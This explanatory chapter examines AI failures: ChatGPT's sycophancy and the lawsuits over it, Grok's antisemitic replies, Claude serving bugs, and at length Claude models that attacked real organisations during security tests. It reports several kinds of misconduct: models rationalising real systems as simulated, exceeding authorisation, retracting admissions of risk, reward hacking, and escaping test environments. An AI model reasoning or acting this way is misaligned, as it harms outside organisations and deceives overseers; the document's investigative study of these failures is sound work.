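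In the simulations, users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic spiralled much less often, though some still did. They quickly detected very strong sycophancy and became sceptical. If real people behave similarly, the April update may have been easier to catch because its flattery was so obvious, and a milder version could have stayed in use for much longer.

### Deaths and delusions in court

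Families have blamed ChatGPT for suicides and a killing, mostly in lawsuits about GPT-4o. Few of these claims depend on the version that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critique written at the time, noted that ChatGPT had already been reinforcing some people's delusions and that the update made this much worse.

The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life and validated his most self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denied responsibility and attributed the harm, so far as it had any identifiable cause, to his misuse or unintended use of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. OpenAI was using "misuse" more broadly than safety researchers usually do, since a person in distress who asks for help or agreement is not trying to do harm.

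In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother and then himself. Both estates are suing OpenAI and allege that ChatGPT strengthened his delusions, including his belief that she was spying on him. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge let his estate's case continue. The judge ruled that the case was different enough from her estate's case to proceed alongside it, but did not rule on whether ChatGPT had caused the deaths.

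In another case, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, allege that GPT-4o drew up a schedule for stopping her medication and urged her to hide it from her doctors. She died in February 2026, and OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer app the next day, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said newer models were better at recognising when someone needs urgent attention (Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026)).

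A California court agreed in February 2026 to coordinate twelve of the lawsuits in San Francisco, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). By 1 December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The two sides still disagreed about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would exempt it from the stricter rules of product liability.

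Eight US states also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly for allegedly misleading the public about safety. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states treat sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulated users to keep them engaged, whereas OpenAI's accounts describe the flattery as an accident. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them (Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*).

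Some of ChatGPT's alleged replies are alarming, and chat logs can confirm whether it wrote them, but the logs alone cannot establish what the person would have done after a better answer. The number of lawsuits does not measure risk either, because some of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users will die by suicide whatever a chatbot writes. A stronger estimate of the risk would have to compare similar people who used more and less sycophantic versions.

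### Returning to an earlier model

AECL repaired the Therac-25 by changing a few instructions, and Waymo's hotfix changed one ranking. OpenAI could not make a similar edit because the feedback, memory and data changes had all affected the same weights. Removing only the flattery would have required more training, with uncertain results, so OpenAI replaced the whole model.

This kind of repair, called a rollback, works without a diagnosis. If a failure is a regression, the older version will not have it, and everything the developer learned from running that version still applies. But a rollback removes useful changes along with the harmful one. It also restores the older version's own faults, which here included some sycophancy, and it cannot undo the effects of advice people have already received.

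OpenAI said it would change its training methods and system prompts to steer the model away from flattery, and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction may not be enough, because someone who enjoys hearing that they are right may stay satisfied for months. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues were more willing to return to the sycophantic model, so if OpenAI measured long-term satisfaction by whether people came back, it could reward flattery again.

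OpenAI's promised changes to testing address the failure more directly. The company said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a model, even when A/B tests look good and the evidence is only qualitative. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early. Volunteers may be more confident with the technology than other users, so this phase could miss problems that mainly affect vulnerable people.

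### Sycophancy after the rollback

Researchers later found sycophancy in other models too, including models from other companies. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models from several companies 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had voted that the writer of each post was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. When given statements about potentially harmful behaviour, such as deception or self-harm, they endorsed the behaviour in 47% of cases.

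The version published in *Science* under the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), reports that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. According to The Decoder, even the least sycophantic model affirmed them far more often than people did. In one example it gives, someone asked whether it was acceptable to leave rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply said visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up.

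OpenAI says its newer models recognise urgent situations better, but this does not show that they flatter less, because a model can respond well to an emergency and still agree too readily in ordinary conversations. Allegations have also continued since OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer app. The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death in conversations after the removal.

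A release test for sycophancy also has to avoid rewarding the opposite fault, since a model that told everyone they were wrong would get a perfect score on the 2,000 Reddit posts. Testers would need to include disputes in which the writer had behaved well, and check that the model could distinguish them from those in which the writer was wrong.

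## Ordinary software bugs around a trained model: Grok and Claude in 2025

The April update made ChatGPT more flattering by changing the model's weights. A chatbot can also misbehave because of the conventional software that prepares its model's input, picks a server to run the model on and turns the results into text. In 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, blamed a code change for antisemitic posts by its chatbot Grok, and Anthropic traced worse answers from its chatbot Claude to three bugs in the software that runs it. The evidence for a purely conventional cause is much stronger for Claude than for Grok.

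### Grok and the old instructions

Users of the social network X can tag Grok in a post and get a public reply. On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in some of these replies and called itself "MechaHitler" in one. In some cases nobody had prompted it to mention the Nazis, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

| Date (Pacific time) | Event |
|---|---|
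| 4 to 6 July | xAI changes Grok's published system prompt; some antisemitic replies appear |
| 7 July, about 11 p.m. | A code change adds old instructions to Grok's input |
| 8 July, morning | xAI notices the replies and starts to investigate |
| 8 July, about 3:13 p.m. | xAI switches Grok off on X |
| 9 July | Grok 4 replaces Grok 3 |
| 11 July, late evening | xAI apologises and publishes its explanation |

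People first suspected the weekend's changes to the system prompt. According to PBS's *Why does the AI-powered chatbot Grok post false, offensive things on X*, xAI had told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. The company had also told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", but removed that instruction on 8 July, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

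xAI's own explanation was different. Its statement, which *Groks instructies* reproduces in full, blames a change to code that runs before the model receives its input. For about 16 hours this code added a set of outdated instructions that the company no longer meant to use. xAI's staff ran ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see what each one does, and identified three passages as the cause. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the last to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

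According to xAI, these lines led Grok to go along with whatever earlier posts in a thread expressed, including hatred, when it should have refused. The company deleted the old instructions, then simulated the threads that had triggered the bad replies to confirm that the problem was gone. It also said that no other service using its models was affected.

The code change was a conventional fault, and anyone can read the instructions it added, but an engineer could not have predicted from them what Grok would write. Engineers could explain the Therac-25's counter fault by reading the code, whereas xAI had to run experiments to find out which sentences in the instructions affected Grok's output.

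### Doubts about xAI's explanation

The timing of the code change fits only part of Grok's behaviour. MS NOW's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster* describes a thread from the weekend, at least a day before the code change, in which Grok claimed that Jewish executives dominate the major film studios and influence what they produce. Before the weekend's update, Grok had criticised the idea that Jews control Hollywood as an antisemitic myth.

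Willison noticed that one of the lines xAI blamed, the sentence about offending people who are politically correct, did not appear anywhere in the history of Grok's published system prompts. xAI had published these prompts since May, when an "unauthorized modification" made the chatbot keep bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. The line's absence does not contradict xAI, since the old instructions could have come from an earlier period or from private code, but outsiders cannot verify them.

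The repair is also poor evidence of which instructions caused the hateful replies. On 8 July Grok was receiving both the old instructions and those added over the weekend, and xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line and switched Grok off on the same day. Only the ablations, which tested Grok with and without each line, could separate the effects of the two sets, and xAI did not publish how often Grok produced hateful replies in those tests.

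Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University who used to work at Twitter, thought a change in training was a more likely cause of Grok's hateful replies than a system prompt. He said in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that a developer would normally prevent such replies during training or with a separate filter, so a single instruction should not have been the only safeguard. Messing was commenting on the instruction published that weekend, before xAI released its full statement, but his point about safeguards also applies to the old instructions.

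### How much the model contributed

A language model can praise Hitler only if it has learned to produce such text. Grok's training data included posts from X, but most large models are trained on plenty of hateful writing, so it is more useful to ask why Grok's later training did not prevent it from praising Hitler.

A test by the *New York Times* suggests that instructions could change many of Grok's answers, but that some learned tendencies persisted. Reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through its developer interface, using system prompts from different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. With the 11 July prompt, the answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, but they still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. The test did not cover antisemitism or the old instructions that xAI blamed.

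Some evidence also suggests that Grok was weak in this area after xAI deleted those instructions. The Anti-Defamation League tested six leading models in more than 25,000 chats between August and October 2025, and scored them from 0 to 100 on how well they recognised and countered antisemitic and extremist material. Claude scored highest with 80 and Grok lowest with 21, according to Babel's *Дослідження*. A low score could mean that a model failed to object to a harmful request, which is less serious than volunteering praise for Hitler. xAI had also moved to Grok 4 by then, so the result is only indirect evidence about July.

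The hateful replies on 8 July most plausibly needed both the instructions and a model that would follow them that far. A fault tree would join the two with an AND gate. On this explanation, removing either would have prevented the harm, so it makes no sense to assign, say, 70% of it to the instructions and 30% to the model. The weekend's replies make the model look more important, since they suggest that different instructions could produce similar remarks.

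xAI could have tested this by giving the same old instructions and threads to models with different training. If those models had refused, the company would have had good evidence that Grok's training was part of the cause. Its statement does not mention such a test.

### Three bugs in the software that runs Claude

Anthropic's case is simpler because the company found specific errors outside the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes them.

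| Bug | Models and start | Share of requests | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | Sonnet 4, from 5 August | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | New routing rules from 4 September |
| Server misconfiguration | Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, from 25 August | Not published | Rollback on 2 September |
| Compiler fault | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3, from 26 August | Not published | Rollbacks from 4 September, then a new selection method |

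The first bug sent some short requests to servers Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could read much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests over the available servers, caused many more requests to be misrouted, and the worst hour came two days later. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one request misrouted. The bug was much rarer on other companies' platforms, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's.

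The second bug affected how the model chose tokens, the pieces of text it produces one at a time. A faulty setting occasionally gave a high probability to a token that rarely belonged in the answer. Someone who asked a question in English might get a Thai word in the middle of the reply, and a programmer might get code with an obvious syntax error.

The compiler fault took longest to understand. Claude's model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and other software then picks one at random from the most likely. The model did its calculations with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits to make them faster. Different parts of the program could then identify different tokens as the most likely, and the most likely token was sometimes left out of the choice. Engineers added a workaround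 in December 2024. In August 2025 they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed. The workaround had been hiding another fault in a fast approximate method for finding the most likely tokens, which returned completely wrong results with some models and some sizes of batch (the group of requests that a chip processes together).

An improvement elsewhere activated this dormant fault, as happened with the old ranking of goals in Waymo's cars. Anthropic switched to an exact method, although it was slightly slower.

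The three bugs did little harm. People got worse answers for a few weeks, and Anthropic does not report that anyone was hurt.

### Why the bugs took weeks to find

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late that month. Language models give varied answers and make mistakes even when everything works, so the first complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback.

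A calculation shows how well this variation can hide a bug. Suppose a model normally gets a share $p$ of test questions right, and a bug that affects a share $q$ of requests lowers its score on those requests by $d$. Its overall score then falls by $qd$. If testers know the normal score and want the fall to be twice the standard error, the typical size of chance variation, they need about

$$n = \frac{4p(1-p)}{(qd)^2}$$

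questions. Take a model that normally gets 80% right and a bug that reduces this to 60%. If the bug affects 0.8% of requests, as the routing error did at first, testers need about 250,000 questions. At 16% they need about 625. The scores are invented, but with anything like them an ordinary benchmark would have missed the bug for most of August.

Comparing the two types of server directly would have been much easier, but someone would first have had to suspect the servers. With the same invented scores, about 40 questions on each type would give a difference of twice the standard error.

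Several other things delayed that suspicion. The routing was "sticky", so later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same wrong server, and some people had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. The three bugs overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms. Claude often recovered from an isolated mistake, which kept its test scores up, and Anthropic's privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to load balancing.

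The company has since developed tests that better distinguish a working system from a broken one. It also decided to run quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use. This would probably have caught the routing error sooner, because a test on a correctly configured server cannot detect that requests are going elsewhere.

### Counting bugs inside and outside the model

In *Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems* (2023), Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues examined 386 reported issues and fixes from 40 open-source machine-learning systems. They judged that 158 were not real bugs. Of the remaining 228 bugs, 109 (47.8%) affected a machine-learning component, and the rest affected only other code. The share affecting a machine-learning component was 72% in systems built with the toolkit PyTorch and 15% in those built with Keras, so the overall figure depends heavily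 on which systems the researchers sampled.

Both kinds of bug took about equally long to fix, from the opening of the report to its closing, but repairs to machine-learning components needed more separate changes and more people. Developers also accepted fewer of these repairs without a review (13.7%, against 37.8% of other repairs).

The 47.8% refers to mistakes in code, such as a wrong setting for training, not to failures caused by what a model had learned. The study counted a mistake as a machine-learning bug if it affected how the learned component worked, even if the code was outside that component. By that rule, xAI's code change and Anthropic's routing error would both be machine-learning bugs. The researchers also excluded reports that nobody could reproduce and those that developers closed without a fix. Complaints about learned behaviour may often end in one of these ways.

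Bugs are difficult to reproduce from public reports. In their earlier collection of such bugs, Morovati and colleagues could reproduce only about 5% of those they reviewed on the code-sharing site GitHub and 3% of those on the forum Stack Overflow. Reports often left out the data or the software library versions. *When Agents Fail* (2026) extends the sorting to language-model agents and labels 1,268 bug-related posts and code snippets by cause, effect and the part of the agent involved.

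Morovati, Nikanjam and Khomh (2024), in *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software*, built a tool that looks for faults in the code for every stage, from preparing data to running the finished model. In a test on 100 faulty programs, it identified mismatches between the libraries used in training and in deployment with 100% accuracy, but errors in the training objective with only 69%. They also warn that a classifier's wrong answer is not necessarily due to a fault, since even a well-built classifier makes some mistakes. An investigator therefore has to compare how often a failure happens under different conditions.

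### The swap test

An investigator can make that comparison by saving the inputs that led to the failure and replaying them, first with the same model but different surrounding code or instructions, then with the original code and instructions but a different model.

| Does changing the code remove the failure? | Does changing the model remove it? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | A fault in the code or instructions |
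| No | Yes | Learned behaviour |
| Yes | Yes | The failure needs both |
| No | No | Either is enough, or the cause is elsewhere |

xAI reports only the first half of this test for Grok. It cannot use the launch of Grok 4 as the second half, because by then it had also removed the old instructions. OpenAI's rollback of ChatGPT's flattering model was close to the second half, although the company had changed the system prompt as well.

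Removing a failure does not always remove its cause. Shortly after its launch, Grok 4 tended to look up Musk's views when people asked for its opinion, and when they asked for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI changed the prompt to prevent this (Willison, 2025), but also said that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works" (The Decoder, *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*, 2025). The company evidently regarded the new instructions as a workaround for something the model had learned.

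Changing the model can be misleading too. The compiler fault appeared only with certain models, so replacing one Claude model with another might have removed the symptom and wrongly suggested that the original model was at fault. Anthropic's engineers made a better comparison by taking a small program that triggered the fault and running it on an ordinary processor, where it gave the right results. Apart from small rounding differences, a model's weights determine the probabilities it should calculate for a given input. If two machines run the same weights on the same input and get clearly different probabilities, the fault must be in the software or hardware. Grok's case has no such reference, because nothing specifies exactly what a model should write when someone tells it to be engaging.

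The test also needs many repetitions. If a chatbot produces a hateful reply once in 1,000 attempts, engineers need about 3,000 clean replies after a change, by the rule of three, to show that the rate has fallen. Some faults also change while engineers examine them. The compiler fault came and went depending on whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, but rolled back the change for that model without knowing whether the fault had affected it.

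## Claude's attacks on real systems during tests, 2026

Anthropic traced Claude's bad answers in 2025 to errors in the software around the model. In 2026 it had to explain why several Claude models had attacked real organisations during security tests, but much of the evidence concerned the models' own choices. The company changed its diagnosis within six weeks, after it stopped accepting the models' explanations without question.

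All four incidents began as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must obtain hidden information from a fictional target. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had left the connection open. Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, and then got into a security company's database. Opus 4.7 copied and deleted user records at a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. An unreleased research model broke into an unrelated company's systems, and an early version of Opus 4.6 read one person's private information in another organisation's systems. The models were pursuing their assigned task in every incident. Fortune (2026) reported that none of the organisations in the first three incidents had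 noticed the intrusions before Anthropic contacted them.

### From operational failure to biased reasoning

On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure. A harness is the software that connects a model to its task, and alignment is the match between a model's behaviour and what its developers intend. Anthropic's reasons were that it had given the models false information and that the models, in their written reasoning, kept describing real systems as parts of a simulation.

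The July account also compared the three models. Opus 4.7, the oldest, continued after recognising that its target was real. Mythos 5 suspected that its target was real but convinced itself otherwise. The research model, the newest, eventually stopped. Anthropic thought this might mean that more advanced models respond better, but warned against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases.

A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to both poor operational security and the models' behaviour. Anthropic published its full analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), on 9 September. It found biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even though this could cause harm. The company wrote that it should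 not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on Claude's own statements. It also disclosed the Opus 4.6 incident, which its first search of 141,006 test sessions had missed (The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*).

The two diagnoses require different fixes. If the false information had only misled the models, sealed test environments and accurate instructions would be enough. Those measures would not be enough for a model that tends to reach whatever conclusion lets it continue, because it could also cause harm in a properly run test or outside testing.

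### The same evidence in and out of context

These models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before each action. It is the most direct record of why a model acted, but it does not always include everything that influenced the model. Mythos 5's reasoning described new evidence as part of the simulation in 72% of cases, and did not address whether it was in 27%. It clearly treated the evidence as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, or about 1%. After one of these, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the software on the real internet would be wrong, then decided that it was probably in a simulation.

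Anthropic then showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5 and asked them whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be real. The model could therefore recognise most of the evidence as real, but something about its situation during the run kept it from doing so.

The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the copies had to answer a direct question and the model in the run could ignore it. This difference does not explain much of the gap, since even when Mythos 5 took a position during the run, it chose "real" less than 2% of the time.

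A better objection is that the copies lacked the earlier context, which included Anthropic's false assurance. A person told by the organisers that there was no internet connection would also discount realistic details, because such exercises often contain them. Suppose the assurance justifies odds of 99 to 1 that everything is simulated, and each new piece of evidence is twice as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. If the pieces are independent, seven of them multiply the odds in favour of the real internet by 128, which makes it more likely than a simulation. Trust in the organisers could then explain the first few errors, but not an error that lasted for hours.

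But the pieces of evidence are not independent if the alternative is a very careful replica of the internet, which would produce all of them. Mythos 5 should have tested for a replica before doing anything harmful, but it never did so systematically. The research model ran such tests and deliberated at length, but still got the wrong answer. In its reasoning during this period, it counted 31% of the evidence as real, whereas a separate copy counted 66%. When Anthropic replayed the period, the model concluded 75% of the time that it was in a simulation, so the original error was not a one-time occurrence.

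The comparison is good evidence that context changed how the models interpreted what they saw, but it cannot separate the effect of the false assurance from the effects of the unfinished task or the models' earlier decisions.

### Asking the model about its actions

Anthropic also cut the records off at various points, inserted a question, and sampled the model's answers. Soon after Mythos 5 decided to publish the software, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88% of its answers. That share fell to about 15% over the next 200 actions and was near zero when it published the software. Its stated confidence that it was in a simulation grew while evidence against this accumulated.

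During a long run, the software occasionally replaces the model's history with a shorter summary. After the second replacement, the share of answers acknowledging real effects jumped to about 40%. The outside world had not changed, so the detailed history had probably helped keep the model denying those effects.

Mythos 5's answers also varied with how Anthropic asked, and they cannot all be honest reports of the same belief. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers normally, but in 27% when told the answer would stay private. When it admitted some chance of harm and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to between 1% and 2% when challenged.

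Recklessness is easier to establish than belief. Let $p$ be the model's stated probability that the target is real, $H$ the harm if it is, and $B$ the benefit of continuing if it is not. Continuing makes sense only if

$$pH < (1-p)B.$$

At a $p$ of 5%, the decision would be justified only if the harm were less than 19 times the benefit. The harm from publishing malicious software where anyone can install it is surely more than 19 times the benefit of solving a practice exercise, so the decision was reckless even if the 5% estimate was sincere.

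Opus 4.7 said in 89% of its answers that the company it was attacking was real, but in 75% it also said that it had authorisation. When the investigators asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the authorisation did not cover such a system. The research model likewise admitted at least some bias whenever a question described its bias.

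These confessions are weak evidence because the questions suggested the answer and chatbots tend to agree with the people they talk to. Making the same accusation to a model that had reasoned well would show how often it confessed falsely.

### Resampling the run with edited evidence

In resampling, investigators rerun a model from a chosen point in a recorded run, often after editing what it has just seen. Let $h$ be the original record up to that point, $h'$ the edited record, and $A$ the harmful action. The effect of the edit is

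$$\Delta = P(A \mid h') - P(A \mid h).$$

Both probabilities must be estimated from many reruns, because the model's behavior is partly random. With 50 reruns of each version and rates near one half, the standard error of $\Delta$ is about 10 percentage points, so only a difference of about 20 points or more would be clearly distinguishable from chance.

| Model | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to decide on publishing | Stronger signs that the internet is real | Says the target may be real in 88% of reruns instead of 11%; still acts outside the test environment in about 45% |
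| Mythos 5 | Explicit statement that the system is on the public internet | Never publishes by the original route; looks for a simulated way to publish in 22% |
| Mythos 5, near harmful actions | Reminder of the task's limits as the last message | Stops in 90% |
| Mythos 5, near harmful actions | The same reminder three turns earlier | Stops in 40% |
| Research model, where it originally stopped | None | Stops within ten actions in 5.5% |
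| Research model, where it originally stopped | Its reasoning begins by asserting that the target is real | Stops in 100% |
| Opus 4.7 | Record showing that the company has existed for years | Acts on the target in 67%, compared with 69% without the edit |
| Opus 4.7 | Notice on the target's system that access is not permitted | Acts on the target in 23%, nearly always only to read |

Editing the evidence changed what Mythos 5 said much more than what it did. If a sincere belief that the system was simulated had been the main reason the model was willing to attack, weakening that belief should have reduced the attacks. Instead, the model often noted that the internet looked real and proceeded anyway. Only an explicit statement that the system was real deterred it.

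The research model's stated reasoning seems to have affected its actions more. It never backed off when its reasoning was made to start with the claim that the internet was simulated, and it always backed off when made to start with the opposite claim. With Opus 4.7, signs of authorisation changed the outcome but signs of realism did not, as one would expect if the model already accepted that the target was real. Investigators therefore have to test, for each model and decision, whether the chain of thought explains the model's actions.

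The reminder told Mythos 5 to deal only with systems named in its task. The model never stopped in these reruns without the reminder. It stopped 55% of the time when there was one turn between the reminder and the action, and 45% of the time when there were two. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect, in which a few turns of the model's own activity can override an instruction. If the intervening turns came from the original run, as seems likely, the model was also reading a history in which it had already ignored the reminder. It might have taken this as a sign that the reminder did not apply. Letting the model respond freely right after the reminder, and then following it for several turns, would help distinguish the two explanations.

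The research model's 5.5% stopping rate undermines Anthropic's optimism in July, when it cited the model's decision to stop as a hopeful sign. In most reruns, the model carried on. If it has an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it has an even chance of stopping within about 12 stretches, or 120 actions. If its decisions are closely linked, a model that does not stop early might never stop. Anthropic does not know which assumption is closer to the truth.

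Another edit suggests that the research model kept going because the original run gave it no way to quit without penalty. Its assigned target had shut down partway through the exercise, so it could no longer complete the task. When Anthropic added an instruction explaining how to end an impossible task without penalty, the model always ended the task within four turns of discovering the shutdown. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but the command to do so did not work.

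Resampling has limits. In longer reruns, another Claude model simulated the outside world's responses, which may have been unrealistic. The reruns also began partway through, so they retained the model's earlier misconduct, which may have made further misconduct more likely. Language models classified most of the results, and Anthropic could not check them all by hand. Comparisons between edited and unedited reruns are more reliable than the absolute rates, because the same classifier judged both.

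### Readings of internal activations

Anthropic used two tools to look for beliefs that the models had not written down. Both examine activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. One, a natural language autoencoder, turns a set of activations into a paragraph describing them. The other, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word.

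Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in the reasoning for 234 actions. In 44 of these cases (19%), the autoencoder's description indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did. Under the template lens, signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" appeared at 11.6% of positions in sentences about the simulation, compared with 8.2% in similar text.

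The investigators also looked for rationalisation in answers where Mythos 5 called its actions harmless, and found a stable signal in 103 of 2,430 (4%). One of the tool's descriptions was "building a justification for continuing", but the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the tool may only have described that text.

Anthropic regards these results as inconclusive by themselves, and the autoencoder can also produce false readings. The readings would be more useful if researchers had first tested the autoencoder in cases where they already knew what the model knew, for example by telling some copies the truth about the internet connection and others a falsehood. The readings are consistent with Mythos 5 having doubts it did not write down, but the resampling results are much stronger grounds for distrusting its stated reasons.

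### Other models in the same position

Anthropic ran the swap test described for Grok, which changes the model but keeps the input the same, from the point where Mythos 5 had committed itself to publishing. Mythos 5 declined the next step in only about 23% of reruns. Most of the other models declined in more than half, and Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 declined in all of them. An explicit statement about the internet had also stopped Mythos 5, so the failure seems to have needed both the situation it was in and something specific to that model.

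The result does not hold consistently across the other incidents. Opus 5 always held back when put in Mythos 5's place, but it almost never did at the point where the research model began to attack its target's neighbours. A single rate of recklessness for each model would hide such differences. These reruns also covered only one turn, and each model had to continue from another model's actions.

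Anthropic therefore built simulated exercises that started from scratch. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of the runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1. In other tasks that a model could not finish without crossing a boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the worst model on this test too, but by its own figures the older Sonnet 4.6 tried in 70% of runs.

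Whenever Mythos 5 caused severe harm in these simulations, it had correctly concluded that the systems or people in them were fake. This makes the simulations a flawed way to study this failure, because a low rate of severe harm could mean that a model is more careful or only that it found the simulation convincing.

Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened test environment in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The drop is too large to dismiss, but Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, so its behaviour on real systems may not have improved as much.

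### Looking for the cause in training

Resampling can show which evidence or instruction would have changed an action, but not why the model had learned to respond that way. To find out why, Anthropic searched the tasks it uses for reinforcement learning, which it calls environments, but found no single root cause for the biased reasoning.

Classifiers flagged mild forms of biased reasoning in 3.4% of Mythos 5's episodes early in training and 2.0% late in training. In the most common form, the model argued that it could break a rule because the tests would not check for violations. In about 0.025% of all episodes, it justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying that the environment was simulated. Most of these episodes came from computer-use tasks, some of which were faulty and could not be solved.

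Because the rates did not rise during training, Anthropic thinks the environments were not consistently rewarding biased reasoning. That is reasonable, but training could still have contributed. The websites in these tasks were simulated, so a model that always assumed a simulation would seldom lose reward, much as the CoinRun agent lost none by running right. Investigators could call this a training shortfall, because training included too few cases in which the assumption was wrong, or a distribution failure, because the real internet differed from the training tasks.

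Anthropic found stronger evidence about early training environments it had left out of Mythos 5. These rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible, and the company worried that they made it lazy. It trained one version with the environments and one without. Employees found the version without them much more usable, and it scored only slightly worse on alignment tests, within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version and now considers removing the environments a mistake.

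To test this, the company resumed training from a midway checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) with a broader set of alignment environments. It scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better. In 12 simulated scenarios, the midway checkpoint averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1, and the version trained with the broader set averaged 2.8.

This comparison is the most direct evidence about training, because both versions started from the same weights. It is stronger evidence that the new environments helped than that the old ones caused the problem, because the new environments were more diverse than the few Anthropic had removed. Several older Claude models scored worse than Mythos 5 on biased reasoning, with averages of about 4.5 to 5.9, so biased reasoning alone does not explain why Mythos 5 went to such lengths. Greater capability or persistence may have made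 this common weakness more dangerous.

### Reward hacking and its spread

Anthropic suspects that reward hacking contributed to the incidents. A model rewarded for cheating may become generally willing to break limits to succeed, including on tasks where nobody rewarded cheating.

Anthropic had seen a mild version of this in February 2026, while training a model called Mythos Preview. The model began leaving notes for "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also added excessive caveats to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. The company discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from a checkpoint that had not learned the behaviour.

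By spring, the company was producing new environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes for about a month and reviewed the environments. It flagged over 10% of those in its production mix for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and incorrect settings, and put them back only after repairs. Some flawed environments still got through, partly because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

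Anthropic also found that it had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought in some runs. This can teach a model to hide its actual reasoning, so the written reasoning of any model trained that way would be less reliable evidence in an investigation.

To study the effects of faulty training environments, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real ones that models had exploited or reviewers had found exploitable. The resulting model had a strong tendency to pursue high scores. In simulations, it broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems, tampered with its own reward and gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic also ran the security simulations on the model from before this training and on several of its public models, and none misbehaved to the same degree.

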